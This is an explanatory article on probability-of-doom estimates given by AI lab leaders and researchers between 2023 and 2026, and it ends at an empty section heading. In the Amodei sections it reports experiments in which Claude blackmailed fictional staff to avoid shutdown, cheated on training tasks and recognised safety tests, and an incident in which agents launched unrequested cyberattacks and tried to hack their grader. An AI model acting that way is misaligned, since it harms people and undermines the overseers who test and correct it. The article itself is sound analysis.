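# Probabilities of AI catastrophe stated by frontier lab leaders and alignment researchers, 2023 to 2026

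## What is a "probability of doom", and why do AI researchers state one?

In the week of 8 September 2026, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction, after Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, posted warnings on X. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described a specialist debate that had suddenly become a question for lawmakers, investors and ordinary people.

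A probability of doom, informally called p(doom), is one person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Speakers often leave "doom" undefined. The Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* called p(doom) a best guess and said no scientific method exists for working out the odds. People who state one include the heads of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, also state one.

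### Credences and frequencies

A p(doom) is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It differs from a measured frequency such as an aircraft accident rate, which a safety agency calculates by dividing the number of crashes in some period by the number of flights. If ten million flights include five crashes, the rate is one in two million, and anybody who repeats the count gets the same answer. Nobody can calculate such a rate for human extinction caused by AI, because there are no past cases to count.

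In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) contrasts p(doom) with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on a century of safety data, and with rain forecasts, which are based on physics and long weather records. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and concludes that the number is worthless. She is right that nobody has measured anything, but her conclusion is too strong. People often estimate the chances of one-off events and act on those estimates. For example, a couple deciding whether to give notice on their flat has some idea of how likely their house purchase is to fall through, even without data on how often that particular seller backs out.

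A credence also has a definite meaning. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance should think it fair to take a bet that wins £9 if the event happens and loses £1 if it doesn't. Over many such judgments, about one in ten of the events they rate at 10 percent should happen, which can be checked against a long enough record.

Estimates of extinction risk are hard to test. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls two remedies that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock proposed for vague expert predictions: tie the forecast to an objective measure, then set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting doesn't work well when the forecast is the death of all humans. Betting on the outcome has a similar problem, since nobody would be alive to collect if the forecast came true.

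So the numbers are loose, and the more candid of the people who give them admit it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, yet Axios quotes him as telling CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". How loose is that? Isaac King's post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024), drew an exchange on the point. One reader supposed that the estimates are good to within a factor of ten at best. Another replied that around 10 percent this covers everything from about 1 to 50 percent. (A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Divide the odds by ten and they become 1 to 90, or about 1 percent; multiply them by ten and they become 10 to 9, or a little over 50.)

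Most listeners take a stated probability of doom to be much firmer than a personal guess. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) gives the example of a lab employee who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 20 percent. Colleagues understand roughly "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". A member of the public hears an expert speaking about their own field and assumes the figure came from a procedure, as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls do. Valentine compares the employee to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05 percent chance of going bust, then admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Axios uses the comparison of Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in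 catastrophe.

### Why put a number on it

AI researchers state a probability mainly because decisions depend on probabilities as well as stakes. Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a simple example. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician, agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he was unsure how worried he ought to be. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is one thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion.

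The result of the calculation depends only on the size of the reduction in risk, not on whether the risk starts at 5 percent or 50, which makes it attractive to people who disagree about p(doom). But nobody knows how to detect a change of one thousandth in a quantity that people can guess only to within a factor of ten.

It is also harder to be evasive with a number than with an adjective. "A serious risk" might mean 1 percent to one speaker and 40 percent to another, and they might never discover that they disagree. According to Harford, Tetlock complained that expert forecasters were so vague that nobody could hold them to account.

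King objects on practical grounds. He thinks explicit probabilities and AI extinction both seem strange to most people, so a speaker who presents them together invites the audience to dismiss both. Campaigners persuaded the world to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously without building the public case around specific probabilities, so he would have people simply say "it's risky". One reader of King's post thought this would fail at the first reply, since an opponent could answer that all technologies are risky and we are still alive. The reader saw no way to rebut that without discussing how large the risk is. That seems right for an argument about policy, where the two sides disagree about the size of the risk, but less obviously right for a first conversation with a stranger.

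Harford questions what such forecasts achieve. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to inform a decision. Even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. He retells a story about planners at a big mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not seriously consider whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. A single figure for doom has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify what the doom would consist of.

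### What "doom" can mean

The outcomes that people have in mind differ a good deal, and the differences matter for every number that follows.

| Outcome | What happens | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All humans die | No |
| AI takeover | AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens, and humans can no longer stop them | Possibly |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity loses control over its future for good | Possibly, and perhaps in comfort |
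| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects | Depends on the case |
| Broader catastrophe | AI contributes to enormous harm, including through misuse and war | Many do, and civilisation may recover |

These senses overlap. A takeover could end in extinction, or it could leave people alive with no say in anything that matters. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, if a person used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. The broadest sense includes what Axios describes as people weaponising powerful AI, for instance to build biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, as well as systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown.

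Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently consider extinction the more likely of the two. Someone can consistently put extinction at 5 percent and existential catastrophe at 40 percent.

The word "existential" is also confusing, because it sounds like a synonym for "extinction". In the discussion of King's post, a reader quotes *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". By that definition, a comfortable future in which humanity has permanently lost control may well qualify. Another reader found the concept too awkward for general use and advised naming the concrete event, such as extinction or AI takeover. In ordinary English, "existential catastrophe" might well cover a social collapse, and probably wouldn't cover a future in which humanity merely never expands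 beyond the solar system.

The same discussion includes an invented dialogue in which two people misunderstand each other because they mean different things by p(doom). Alice gives hers as 90 percent, meaning disempowerment. Bob can't see why AI would kill everyone and gives his as 5 percent, meaning extinction. Both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither is especially worried about extinction, but Bob is willing to accept disempowerment in exchange for having AI. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks humanity will probably keep control, so they never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether losing control would be acceptable.

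Two people can also state the same probability but mean different outcomes. In a hypothetical example from a comment under another post, *Taboo P(doom)*, one person pictures machines taking humans apart for their atoms, and the other pictures a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well. The comment adds that preventing these outcomes could require quite different measures.

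### Time horizons and conditions

A probability of doom also needs a time horizon, the period in which the catastrophe would happen. A refrigerator is very unlikely to break down this month but almost certain to break down eventually, so its owner can give very different probabilities for the two periods without changing her mind.

The time horizon can affect p(doom) just as much. If the risk were a constant 1 percent a year, the probability of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, within ten years and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, within a hundred years. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is constant, but the gap between the two answers doesn't depend on that. King lists "within 5-10 years" and "within 80-200 years" among the meanings he has met, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means "ever".

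Harford points to the Automatic AI Risks Outlook as an example of forecasting that does specify a death toll and dates. In this project, which involves Tetlock, AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050.

A conditional estimate is a probability that holds only if something else is true. One example is "If the airport train isn't running, I'll probably miss my flight." A person can believe this and still be confident of catching the flight, because the train nearly always runs. In discussions of AI, the usual condition is that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work, or AGI) or superintelligence (AI that is much better than people at almost every task). Another common condition is that development doesn't slow down.

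Leaving out the condition can make opposite views look the same. Suppose that only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe. The overall probability is then the chance that somebody builds superintelligence within the period, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. One person thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving this century and a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). Another is certain that it will arrive this century but puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent (1 × 0.1 = 0.1). Both report a p(doom) of 10 percent, though they disagree about how fast the technology is moving and how dangerous it is. Evidence that superintelligence was close would raise the first person's figure towards 50 percent but would not change the second person's.

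Stated probabilities also differ in whether they take other people's views into account, an ambiguity King mentions only in passing. Some people report the probability that their own reasoning leads to, and others report the one they reach after allowing for disagreement from well-informed people, so one person can honestly hold two quite different numbers for the same event.

### From LessWrong to GPT-4

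The term began as shorthand among rationalists, a community centered on the forum LessWrong whose members try to reason in explicit probabilities. The programmer Tim Tyler probably used it first, in a comment there in May 2009. AI researchers picked it up, but for years the people who used it already understood credences, or degrees of belief, and had often read the same books. Crouse (2025), in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, recalls that people once considered it a dark joke.

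Talk of p(doom) spread in 2023. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March, and later that month more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging the labs to stop training more powerful systems for six months (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Hinton left Google that spring and began to warn about the technology in public. By December, *The New York Times* was calling p(doom) "the morbid new statistic that is sweeping Silicon Valley" (quoted in Shendruk).

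As p(doom) came into wider use, people began to state it for other reasons. By the start of 2024, King was complaining that some people quoted a high figure to show which side they were on. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about figures from people whose friends and colleagues all have one.

### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, the most prominent public warning of that year. It called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war", but gave no probability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of three leading labs among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

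The signatories also include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI; and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. According to the press release, leaders from Meta had not signed.

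The Center for AI Safety said it kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. A succinct statement would make this easier and let experts see how many others shared their concern. Its brevity also let people sign without agreeing on much else. The statement refers to extinction but gives no time horizon, and it places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority without comparing their probabilities. People who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it in good conscience.

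Some of the signatories have since given figures in public, including Amodei, who gave a range of 10 to 25 percent. Others have described the risk only in words. Their answers, and those of alignment researchers, raise three questions: how people reasoned to their estimates, whether different people's estimates are comparable, and whether the estimates changed between 2023 and 2026 as evidence came in.

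## What did Dario Amodei mean by 10 to 25 percent?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the best-known p(doom) of any frontier lab leader. His 10 to 25 percent covered a much wider range of disasters than AI killing everyone, though people often quote it as his estimate of that outcome alone.

### The range he gave in 2023

Amodei seems to have first given a figure in public in July 2023, at *Fortune*'s Brainstorm Tech conference. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, quotes him putting the risk at "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", where "go wrong" could mean almost anything.

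Three months later, Amodei gave the range he became known for, 10 to 25 percent, on The Logan Bartlett Show. The episode, *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), came out on 6 October and runs for an hour and 49 minutes. The chapter "Probability of AI Catastrophe" is near the end and lasts less than three minutes. A separate chapter, "Will AI destroy humanity?", comes almost forty minutes earlier and lasts 35 seconds.

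Amodei was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and he gave no time frame. His estimate combined several causes. A summary on the news aggregator CryptoRank divides them into failures of the technology itself, such as misaligned systems, and misuse by people, organisations or states, which could include stirring up conflict.

Including misuse can make the figure much larger than an estimate of AI takeover alone. Suppose someone puts the chance of takeover at 10 percent and the chance that people use AI to cause a catastrophe at 10 percent, and treats the two as independent. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, which is in the upper half of Amodei's range. Many such catastrophes would also leave survivors.

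### "Really, really badly"

On 17 September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news outlet Axios, interviewed Amodei on stage in Washington and asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he replied, "I really hate that term." He then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

The 25 percent figure was the top of Amodei's earlier range of 10 to 25 percent. He may have become more worried, or he may have given a single number on stage because it was simpler than a range. Axios notes that he had used 25 percent before.

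Amodei's 75 and 25 percent add up to 100, so they leave no room for a future in between, such as one where AI cures several major diseases and puts a third of office workers permanently out of work, without anyone dying as a result. Few people would say that had gone really, really well. If every future has to count toward one of the two figures, this one probably belongs with the 25 percent, in which case the 25 percent isn't an estimate of extinction.

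Amodei had reason to be thinking about jobs, because he had already told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. If, for illustration, half of his 25 percent consisted of mass unemployment and other disasters that people survive, his probability of extinction could be no higher than 12.5 percent. He hasn't published a breakdown, so nobody else can calculate the actual figure. He may instead have meant only the very worst outcomes and ignored less extreme ones, as people do when they have to answer quickly in front of an audience.

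He didn't say whether the 25 percent was conditional on AI continuing to improve, either. Two months earlier, in a July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he had given a "20 or 25%" chance that AI models would stop getting better within two years. If such a stall were permanent and ruled out catastrophe, an overall risk of 25 percent would imply a risk of 31 to 33 percent given continued progress (0.25 ÷ 0.8 and 0.25 ÷ 0.75). But if he was already assuming continued progress, his overall figure would be lower than 25 percent.

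### How the press retold it

Axios's report explained p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", which made Amodei's reply look like an answer to a question about extinction. Axios's post on X described the question more mildly, as one about the chance that AI ends in disaster. Windows Central embedded that post and reworded the answer in its own text. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reworded it again.

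| Who | What has a 25 percent chance | Does everyone die? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, on stage | "things go really, really badly" | Not necessarily |
| Axios, on X | "AI ends in disaster" | Not necessarily |
| Axios, in its report | AI "destroys humanity" | Yes, on the ordinary reading |
| Windows Central | "AI dooming us all" | Probably |
| TechRadar | "a society-ending disaster" | Not necessarily |

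TechRadar tried to explain what Amodei meant, and included threats to "societal systems" and serious misuse of AI alongside existential risks. This explanation is closer to his 2023 answer than the other rewordings are.

Two Axios articles from 9 September 2026 show how unstable the figure's meaning had become. In an explainer, Axios gave Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent for a "catastrophic outcome". The other article was about his employee Evan Hubinger, who had just put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. To show that Hubinger's view was not new, Axios set Amodei's 25 percent beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, which it described as a chance of extinction. Amodei may not be the most pessimistic of the three, although his figure looks the highest. More than 10 percent for extinction alone, within ten years, could easily be a more pessimistic view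 than 25 percent for any kind of catastrophe at any time.

The journalists aren't entirely to blame. VandeHei used an ambiguous term, and Amodei grumbled about it but answered anyway.

### An essay without a percentage

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. *The Adolescence of Technology* does not explain the 10 to 25 percent figure or give any other probability of catastrophe. Near the start Amodei writes, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood."

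Amodei gives numbers for other things but describes the overall danger in words. He repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and suggests that economies might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. He also reports measurements from mid-2025 indicating that AI models might already double or triple someone's likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. On the overall danger, he thinks that if people act "decisively and carefully", the risks can be overcome and "our odds are good". That could describe a 75 percent chance of success or a 95 percent chance.

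To organise the risks, Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appears in about 2027. A national security adviser would have five things to worry about:

1. The country might have hostile goals of its own. Amodei calls this "autonomy risks", and it includes AI takeover.
2. Terrorists or other malicious people might use its inhabitants to cause destruction.
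3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. It might take part peacefully in the world economy and still cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth.
5. It might change the world so fast that the indirect effects are destabilising.

He doesn't say which of the five is most probable, but he makes some comparisons. He is probably substantially more worried about large, established actors seizing power than about small groups causing destruction. Among the destructive uses, biology worries him most by far. He ranks the actors who might seize power by severity, with the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large datacentres, and finally AI companies, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say.

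These risks would do very different kinds of damage. Hardly anyone thinks unemployment could cause extinction by itself, but misuse could. Amodei's worst case is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, so they could spread uncontrollably and crowd out all other life. If his 25 percent covers all five categories, it combines these outcomes into one number. That reading is a guess, because he doesn't connect the essay to the figure.

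### Why he thinks doom isn't inevitable

Amodei is much more definite in rejecting a probability of 100 percent. He describes the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling.

The argument he has in mind goes roughly like this. Developers train an AI system on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the system learns a general tendency to seek power. Once it is capable enough, it seeks power in the real world, at humanity's expense.

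Amodei thinks people have mistaken a vague story about incentives for a proof. In his experience, neat arguments about what training will produce often turn out to be wrong, and people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often. He also thinks the argument assumes that an AI system will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike characters, or personas, from human writing, and Amodei says later training is believed to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal.

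He accepts a weaker argument in its place. AI models behave strangely for many reasons. Some of that behaviour will be persistent and coherent, and some will be destructive, which could threaten humanity if the system is capable enough. A model trained on stories about AI rebellions might come to expect that it should rebel. Another might conclude that it is playing a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else.

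Amodei supports this with experiments on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In one, researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another, they told it not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then behaved destructively in other ways because, according to Amodei, it had decided it must be a "bad person". Anthropic solved this by telling Claude that cheating on the training tasks was welcome. Amodei thinks there are probably a vast number of such traps in training, and that developers might discover some of them too late. Testing before release may not catch them, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some safety tests as tests.

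Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Amodei is arguing against a caricature of the pessimistic view. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of that view's best-known advocates. Yudkowsky says a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, and that the example uses a single goal because it is easier to follow. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for almost any set of goals, and that he expects the humanlike quirks of current models to disappear as AI becomes more capable.

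He is right about the number of goals, but Amodei's point about personas doesn't depend on it. Plenty of people could make good use of more power and never try to get it, because of the kind of people they are. The main question is whether training can reliably produce a character like that and whether it would last in a system much more capable than any human, and experiments on weaker models can't settle it.

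Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei writes about "autonomy" when he means AI takeover, and that Amodei claims only that things could go wrong, not that they would or probably will. That description is fair, and it's why the essay does little to explain the 25 percent. Amodei argues that catastrophe is possible but not inevitable, which rules out only probabilities of zero and 100 percent. He goes a little further when he denies that misalignment is even "probable, from first principles", yet he also calls it a risk with "a measurable probability of happening" and never says what the measurement would be. Someone could accept every argument in the essay and put the risk at 3 percent or at 40.

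### What he said in the autumn of 2026

Hubinger's warning in September raised the question of whether his boss, Amodei, agreed with him. On 13 September, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported an interview in which Amodei called the pace of AI development a "warning sign" and said, "We need to slow down."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of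 dollars of damage. Unlike the 25 percent, this forecast has a specific event and time frame, but it has no probability. He also thought that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but he didn't say how large the initial risk was.

He came closer to discussing p(doom) itself in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do. The risks can never be exactly zero, he says, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He doesn't appear to have given a new percentage that autumn.

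The very small risk is conditional on good choices and the 25 percent apparently isn't, so the two can be consistent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 2 percent if people make the right choices and 50 percent if they don't. An overall risk of 25 percent would then mean a 52 percent chance that they make the right ones, since 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × 50 is about 25. On this reading, much of Amodei's p(doom) is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, including his own company. It should fall if they behave better, even if nobody learns anything new about AI.

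Amodei's claim about how small the risk would be with the right choices most needs an argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but doesn't argue for it. The choices Amodei names include careful training, better methods for looking inside models, and a willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. These would presumably all help, but that doesn't show how much risk would remain.

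### How much the figure can support

Without a deadline, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe could mean about 2.8 percent a year, if the risk were spread evenly over ten years, or about 0.3 percent a year over a century. Amodei believes powerful AI may be only a few years away, which suggests he means something closer to the ten-year figure, but he hasn't said so.

The outcome is so broad that people might disagree afterwards about whether it had happened. If everyone is alive in 2045 but a third of adults have no prospect of work and a few companies control most governments, Amodei's critics could say that the outcome he gave a 25 percent chance had happened, and his admirers could point out that humanity had survived.

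Amodei hasn't published a derivation of his estimate. Even a rough one would need a probability for each of his five categories, some allowance for the overlap between them, and a threshold for how bad an outcome must be to count. Critics could then dispute specific parts of the estimate, whereas now they can only say that 25 percent seems too high or too low. For example, a biologist might accept his probability of AI takeover but think his probability of engineered pandemics is three times too high.

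Writers can still reasonably quote Amodei as someone who runs a leading AI company and thinks there is a substantial chance that the technology will go terribly wrong, but not as putting the chance of human extinction at one in four.

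## What have the other company heads said, in numbers or in words?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has repeatedly declined to give a percentage like Amodei's, while Elon Musk has given one several times. Most other current and former heads of frontier labs have used phrases such as "non-zero" or "pretty high", which could mean almost any number.

### Sam Altman

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told Connie Loizos of the newsletter StrictlyVC in an interview that the bad case is "like lights out for all of us", according to the LessWrong post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. The phrase soon appeared in news headlines, including Bove's *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT...* (2023) and Jackson's *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot ChatGPT...*.

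Altman described a worst case to Loizos but didn't say how likely it was, and a worst case can have a chance of one in ten or one in a million. He didn't expect an AI to wake up and decide to be evil, but he could see how accidental misuse might go very wrong, and he wanted much more work on safety and alignment.

In October 2025 Altman ranked two dangers, again without giving a number. He told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that he worried more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover. He was thinking of a world where huge numbers of people talk to the same model and it gradually changes their beliefs, although nobody, including the model, intended this. Some people would count this as a kind of AI takeover, but hardly anyone would count it as extinction.

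On 30 July 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He said the odds were "very low" but refused to give a figure or even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He added that anyone who could give an exact number must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. The following month he attacked talk of a 25 percent chance of destroying the world. That figure is the top of Amodei's range, but Amodei's range also covers bad outcomes that would not destroy the world.

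On 11 September, two days after warnings by Anthropic researchers had made headlines, *Fortune* editor-in-chief Alyson Shontell asked Altman whether there was a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction. He said he didn't know how to make such an estimate. Whether the figure was 10, eight or six percent, he said, everyone involved had "a tremendous amount of responsibility" and couldn't let ego or profit get in the way. Companies and governments had to "act such that we are not taking any of those numbers of risk", which he believed they could do. Shontell describes the interview in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), but the fullest account of his reply about extinction is a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Altman says OpenAI's IPO 'won't happen this year'*.

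This is hard to reconcile with what he told TMZ six weeks earlier. People can rule out some values for a probability even if they don't know how to calculate it. A commuter may not know whether her chance of dying on today's drive is one in a million or one in ten million, but she would call 10 percent absurd. Altman didn't call 10 percent absurd, or even too high. He may have become more worried since July, or he may have accepted the number for the sake of argument because he wanted to talk about responsibility in a frightening week.

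It also isn't clear which of two periods Altman had in mind. Reuters described the risk as extinction "by decade's end", which would normally mean by about 2030, but Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, which was in the news that week, covered the next ten years.

In the same interview, Altman proposed that everyone agree on the principle that "we cannot take actions that would risk losing control of the future to AI" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He can't have meant this literally, because it would forbid any training run with even a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a takeover. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) gives a more workable rule, that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible case that people can control and monitor it.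 Somebody would still have to decide how much risk a credible case can leave, and a number would be useful for that.

Three days after the interview, Altman posted on X about two ways for AI progress to "go very badly", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. Humans could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power over everyone else. He wanted a "narrow middle path" between them. The second outcome, like several of the dangers on Amodei's list, needn't kill anyone.

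He made a similar distinction in early October, when he told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening", such as hacks and scams, in return for the benefits of AI. Forster (2026) reports in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* that he would not "accept really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control. The next day, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn summarised an interview he had given to *Vanity Fair*. According to the summary, 赵's *Altman深度访谈* ("In-depth interview with Altman"), he called the probability that AI ends human civilisation non-zero and said this was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. He agreed that some people use talk of extinction as an excuse to concentrate power, but didn't think this made the risk less real. He also pointed out that aircraft still crash despite very strict regulation, and thought the political process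 should decide how much risk is acceptable, not technology companies alone.

A probability can be both "very low" and "non-zero", as one in ten thousand is. But if the probability of catastrophe is non-zero and OpenAI says it will not accept a catastrophic risk, then either all the risk comes from other developers or OpenAI is accepting some of it. The second seems much more likely, and OpenAI would be more candid if it said how much risk it is accepting.

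### Elon Musk

Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs xAI, which develops the Grok models. In May 2023 he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the chance of AI annihilating humanity was small but not zero. He seems to have first given his usual range in March 2024, at the Abundance Summit. He said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that it was "about 10% or 20% or something like that".

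Musk took his range from Hinton, who has called all such estimates wild guesses. The two men's figures are therefore closer to one guess than to two independent estimates, though journalists often list them side by side as if two experts had separately reached the same answer.

Musk's estimates have stayed between 10 and 20 percent, but the outcome he describes has changed. In October 2024, speaking by video to an investment conference in Riyadh, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad". In February 2025, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20 percent chance of "annihilation". AI could go bad without annihilating anyone, so these can't both be careful estimates unless he thinks AI will either work out well or kill everybody, with almost nothing in between. He gave no time horizon for these estimates.

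Later reports have repeated the range without making clear what it means. The June 2025 Axios column *Behind the Curtain* puts Musk's p(doom) at up to 20 percent and describes the outcome both as AI destroying the world and as AI destroying humanity. In September 2026 Shontell wrote that Musk's p(doom) had "hovered between 10% and 20%".

Musk presents his estimate, an 80 percent chance of an excellent future and a 20 percent chance of annihilation, as good news. At the Abundance Summit he said the likely benefits outweighed the danger. Whether they justify the risk depends on how much one values the lives of people who would have been fine without AI. Musk has acted on both sides of that question. He signed the March 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause, and announced xAI less than four months later.

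### Sundar Pichai

When Lex Fridman raised p(doom) on a podcast in June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios. He argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. Pichai gave no percentage, while Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10 percent.

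Pichai was really describing two probabilities. One is the underlying risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if people carry on as they are. The other is the chance that people notice the danger and do enough about it. The final risk is the underlying risk multiplied by the chance that the response fails:

final risk = underlying risk × (1 − chance of a successful response)

Pichai can consistently call the underlying risk "pretty high" and still be an optimist if more obvious danger makes a successful response more likely. To use invented numbers, suppose the underlying risk is 10 percent and, because the danger seems remote, the chance of a successful response is only 20 percent. The final risk is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent. Now suppose the underlying risk is 40 percent and people are so frightened that a successful response is 90 percent likely. The final risk is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percent,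 which is lower even though the technology is more dangerous.

People do sometimes behave like this. Drivers slow down when they see ice, so a visibly icy road may cause fewer deaths than one with a thin, invisible layer. But Pichai's argument holds only if people see the danger before it is too late and are able to slow down. They would not see it in time if an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over.

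It is also uncertain whether AI development can be slowed. Axios notes that JD Vance, the US vice president, said he didn't know whether the government could step in to stop a dangerous AI, partly because China might not pause if the United States did. Events in the autumn of 2026 gave mixed early evidence for Pichai's prediction. Within days of the Anthropic researchers' warnings, the heads of competing labs called for a slower pace, which looks like the rallying he predicted. On 29 September President Trump summoned several of them, including Pichai, to the White House. Forster reports that the meeting produced a voluntary agreement for companies to police themselves instead of formal regulation. Altman later described it as a good start but far from enough.

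Pichai's optimism could also undermine itself, because telling people the risk is low may prevent the alarm he expects to keep it low. A listener therefore shouldn't treat his optimism as a reason to relax, since it depends on other people being alarmed.

### Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman

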